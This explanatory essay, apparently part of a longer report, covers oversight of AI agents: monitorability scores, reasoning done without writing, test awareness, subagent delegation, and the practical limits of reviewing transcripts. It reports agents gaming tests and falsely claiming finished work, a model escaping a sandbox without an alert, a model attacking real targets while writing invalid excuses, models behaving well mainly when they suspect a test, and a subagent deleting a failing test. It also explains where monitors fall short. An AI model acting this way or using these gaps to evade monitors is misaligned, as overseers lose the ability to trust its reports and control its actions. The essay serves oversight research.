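Intervention tests involve a complication, because an agent might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Guan and colleagues give the example of a question with four options. Without the hint, the agent guesses and picks the relevant option 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks that option 85% of the time. The researchers can observe only the 25% and the 85%. From these, they can be sure that the hint caused at least this share of the matching answers:

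$$\frac{0.85 - 0.25}{0.85} \approx 71\%$$

The true share is 0.80/0.85, or 94%. A monitor gets the maximum detection score if it flags 71%, so in this example it could miss a quarter of the real cases without lowering its score. The researchers therefore recommend tasks where the agent would rarely give the hinted answer without the hint.

The overall score is the share of real cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.855. One that flags everything scores zero, and a coin toss scores 0.25. Intervention tests use a slightly modified version of this score.

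The researchers gave the monitor three views of the same agents. Its scores were middling when it had only the actions and final answers, and significantly higher when it had only the written reasoning. It generally did best with the reasoning, actions and answers together.

An agent's reasoning is more informative than its actions, even though the actions do the damage. The same edit to a test file can be an honest repair or a way to cheat, and the reasoning often reveals which. In one impossible coding task, the agent described its shortcut as "arguably cheating". Without that remark, a monitor would have to infer the shortcut's purpose from the code alone.

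Reading an agent's reasoning helps less when misbehaviour takes no thought. In some tests, the agents' tools failed or essential information was missing, and some agents falsely claimed to have done the work. A lie like that needs no planning, and the reasoning sometimes contained no trace of it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also reports very low monitorability scores on a test of whether agents side with a user in personal disputes.

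Agents that reasoned longer were easier to monitor. A company can therefore use a smaller model that reasons longer instead of a larger one that reasons briefly, and get nearly the same ability with better monitoring. The longer reasoning takes more computation, which OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*.

Asking the agent afterwards, for example whether it had used the hint, also helped. It helped less when the monitor received only the agent's reply, without the reasoning behind it. The agents revealed less in their replies than in their reasoning, which is a practical version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

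All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be unusually good at interpreting other OpenAI models. The scores also come from artificial tasks, and OpenAI warns that the results may not carry over to misbehaviour in ordinary use.

### Reasoning that agents no longer write down

Those results came from 2025 models and depended on agents needing to write in order to think. In *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute examined how long such conditions would last, drawing on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. It concluded that current oversight relies on properties of today's systems that are likely to disappear unless developers act to preserve them.

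AISI thinks existing techniques largely work well for now, but the study lists more than twenty ways they could deteriorate. According to Taylor's (2026) summary of *Loss of Oversight*, watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. The experts interviewed disagreed about whether this would be enough to prevent harm, and about whether models that reason entirely in their internal states would replace those that reason in text. Interviews can collect such informed expectations, but they can't measure how fast the change is happening.

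In September 2026, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remained readable and informative. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI released its model anyway, which suggests that bad publicity alone may not protect monitorability.

In December, UK AISI published its own results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down steps. Earlier models solved problems that take a strong student about six minutes. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese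 news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take about 40 minutes. An overseer who reads only the transcript sees the answer to such a problem but none of the reasoning.

Another test used a monitor that had access only to the models' actions. The models tried to get out of a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the least protected version, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The model was also running without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps.

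Written reasoning can also mislead. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often wrote that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that takes the written justification at face value could mistake a real attack for part of the exercise. UK AISI has since introduced real-time monitoring of its tests,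 as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Agents that suspect a test

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave in use. In its December account, UK AISI reported that the pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Good behaviour in a test may therefore depend on recognising the test, much as a driver may slow down only on seeing a speed camera.

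Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests but suspects it is being tested in 960 of them. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, a misbehaviour rate above about 0.3% is unlikely. If suspicion does affect it, only the other 40 tests show how the model acts when it suspects nothing, and 40 clean results can't rule out a misbehaviour rate of 7%. Even those 40 may be a poor guide, since they are probably the ones that least resembled tests of behaviour.

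However, a model that considers whether it is being tested may not act on that thought. If it often considers this in ordinary work too, it might behave equally well there. It is still unclear how much the suspicion changes what the model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, looked for an estimate in Anthropic's published results for the same model. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal signals linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

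A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave agents a task designed to tempt them into cheating, then added one sentence to tell them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task with an unusually blunt announcement. Still, a developer who had tested Fable 5.2 only with the announcement would have underestimated its cheating almost fivefold.

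Suspicion of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the institute's hacking exercise, the model behaved worse when it believed its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence of a problem even if the model believed the situation wasn't real, because that belief can be wrong, as it was in July.

Monitoring during ordinary use avoids part of this difficulty. If a monitor covers nearly all sessions, the overseer has to infer little about the rest from tests. This makes the unmonitored sessions disproportionately important, particularly if an agent can tell which ones they are.

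### Agents that delegate to other agents

On a large job, a lead agent may divide the work among *subagents*, send them instructions and combine their reports. The lead agent is then a principal with its own hidden-action problem, and the human overseer is one step further from the subagents' work.

In the billing example, the lead agent might ask a subagent to make the tests pass. The subagent deletes the one test that fails and reports that all tests pass. The report is true, so the lead agent repeats it. Nothing in the lead agent's transcript looks wrong, because the deletion appears only in the subagent's log.

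Reading each agent's log separately may not be enough to reveal a problem. One subagent might copy customer records into a folder of test data, and another might publish the folder, each following its instructions. To notice this, a monitor needs to know which agent started which, with what instructions, and which files passed between them.

AISI lists four places where an overseer can look for evidence: actions, written reasoning, a model's internal signals and communication between agents. Agents currently communicate mostly in text, which monitors can read. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that if agents exchanged internal numerical states instead, they could quickly become much harder to monitor.

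Even text can be hard to follow. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI published subagents' reasoning from one case of misbehaviour, it added plain-language versions, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests outside assessors working within a company should check whether its monitoring includes calls to subagents.

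### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. It described Anthropic's internal monitoring, much of which took place after the event, and listed among its limitations that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed.

METR reviewed this part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report was far from enough to confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal the risk if it were higher.

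The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these made its monitoring look weaker. Readers of the public report would therefore have got too favourable an impression, for much the same reason as the regulators who watched Cruise's video.

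A review of documents can't establish how much a monitor catches. METR had more direct evidence from an earlier exercise, in which one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher got past the monitors with modest effort, but METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that a model's reasoning reveals more than its actions, and it suggests that overseers would miss more if models stopped writing their reasoning down.

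### Privacy and reading time

A complete transcript of an agent's work also records the person who used it, and can contain an employee's half-finished ideas, a customer's data or a password. OpenAI has a program read everything and show people only the suspicious sessions. This protects privacy, but nobody reviews the sessions the program doesn't flag.

Companies that buy agents often see less of the agents' records than the developer does. OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Developers withhold the original because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers, rather than to everyone.

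The volume of text also limits oversight. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including subagents' logs. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million. At five minutes each, one person would have needed more than 400 working years to review them. Claude reviewed them and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

Reading time also limits how sensitive a monitor can be. In the earlier example of 200 bad sessions among 20 million, a monitor that catches 99% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would score 0.98 on OpenAI's scale but produce about 200,000 false alarms. OpenAI's real monitor raised only about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions, so it must apply a much stricter standard, which usually means missing more bad sessions. Guan and colleagues did not adjust their monitors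 to a fixed rate of false alarms, so we can't tell from their scores how many a stricter monitor would miss.

Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would give a direct estimate of what the monitor misses. But if it misses 80 cases in 20 million sessions, a reader would have to go through an average of 250,000 sessions to find one. At five minutes each, that would take more than ten years of work and intrude on many private conversations. Planting known cases among the real sessions takes much less work, but it measures only how well the monitor catches the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to plant.
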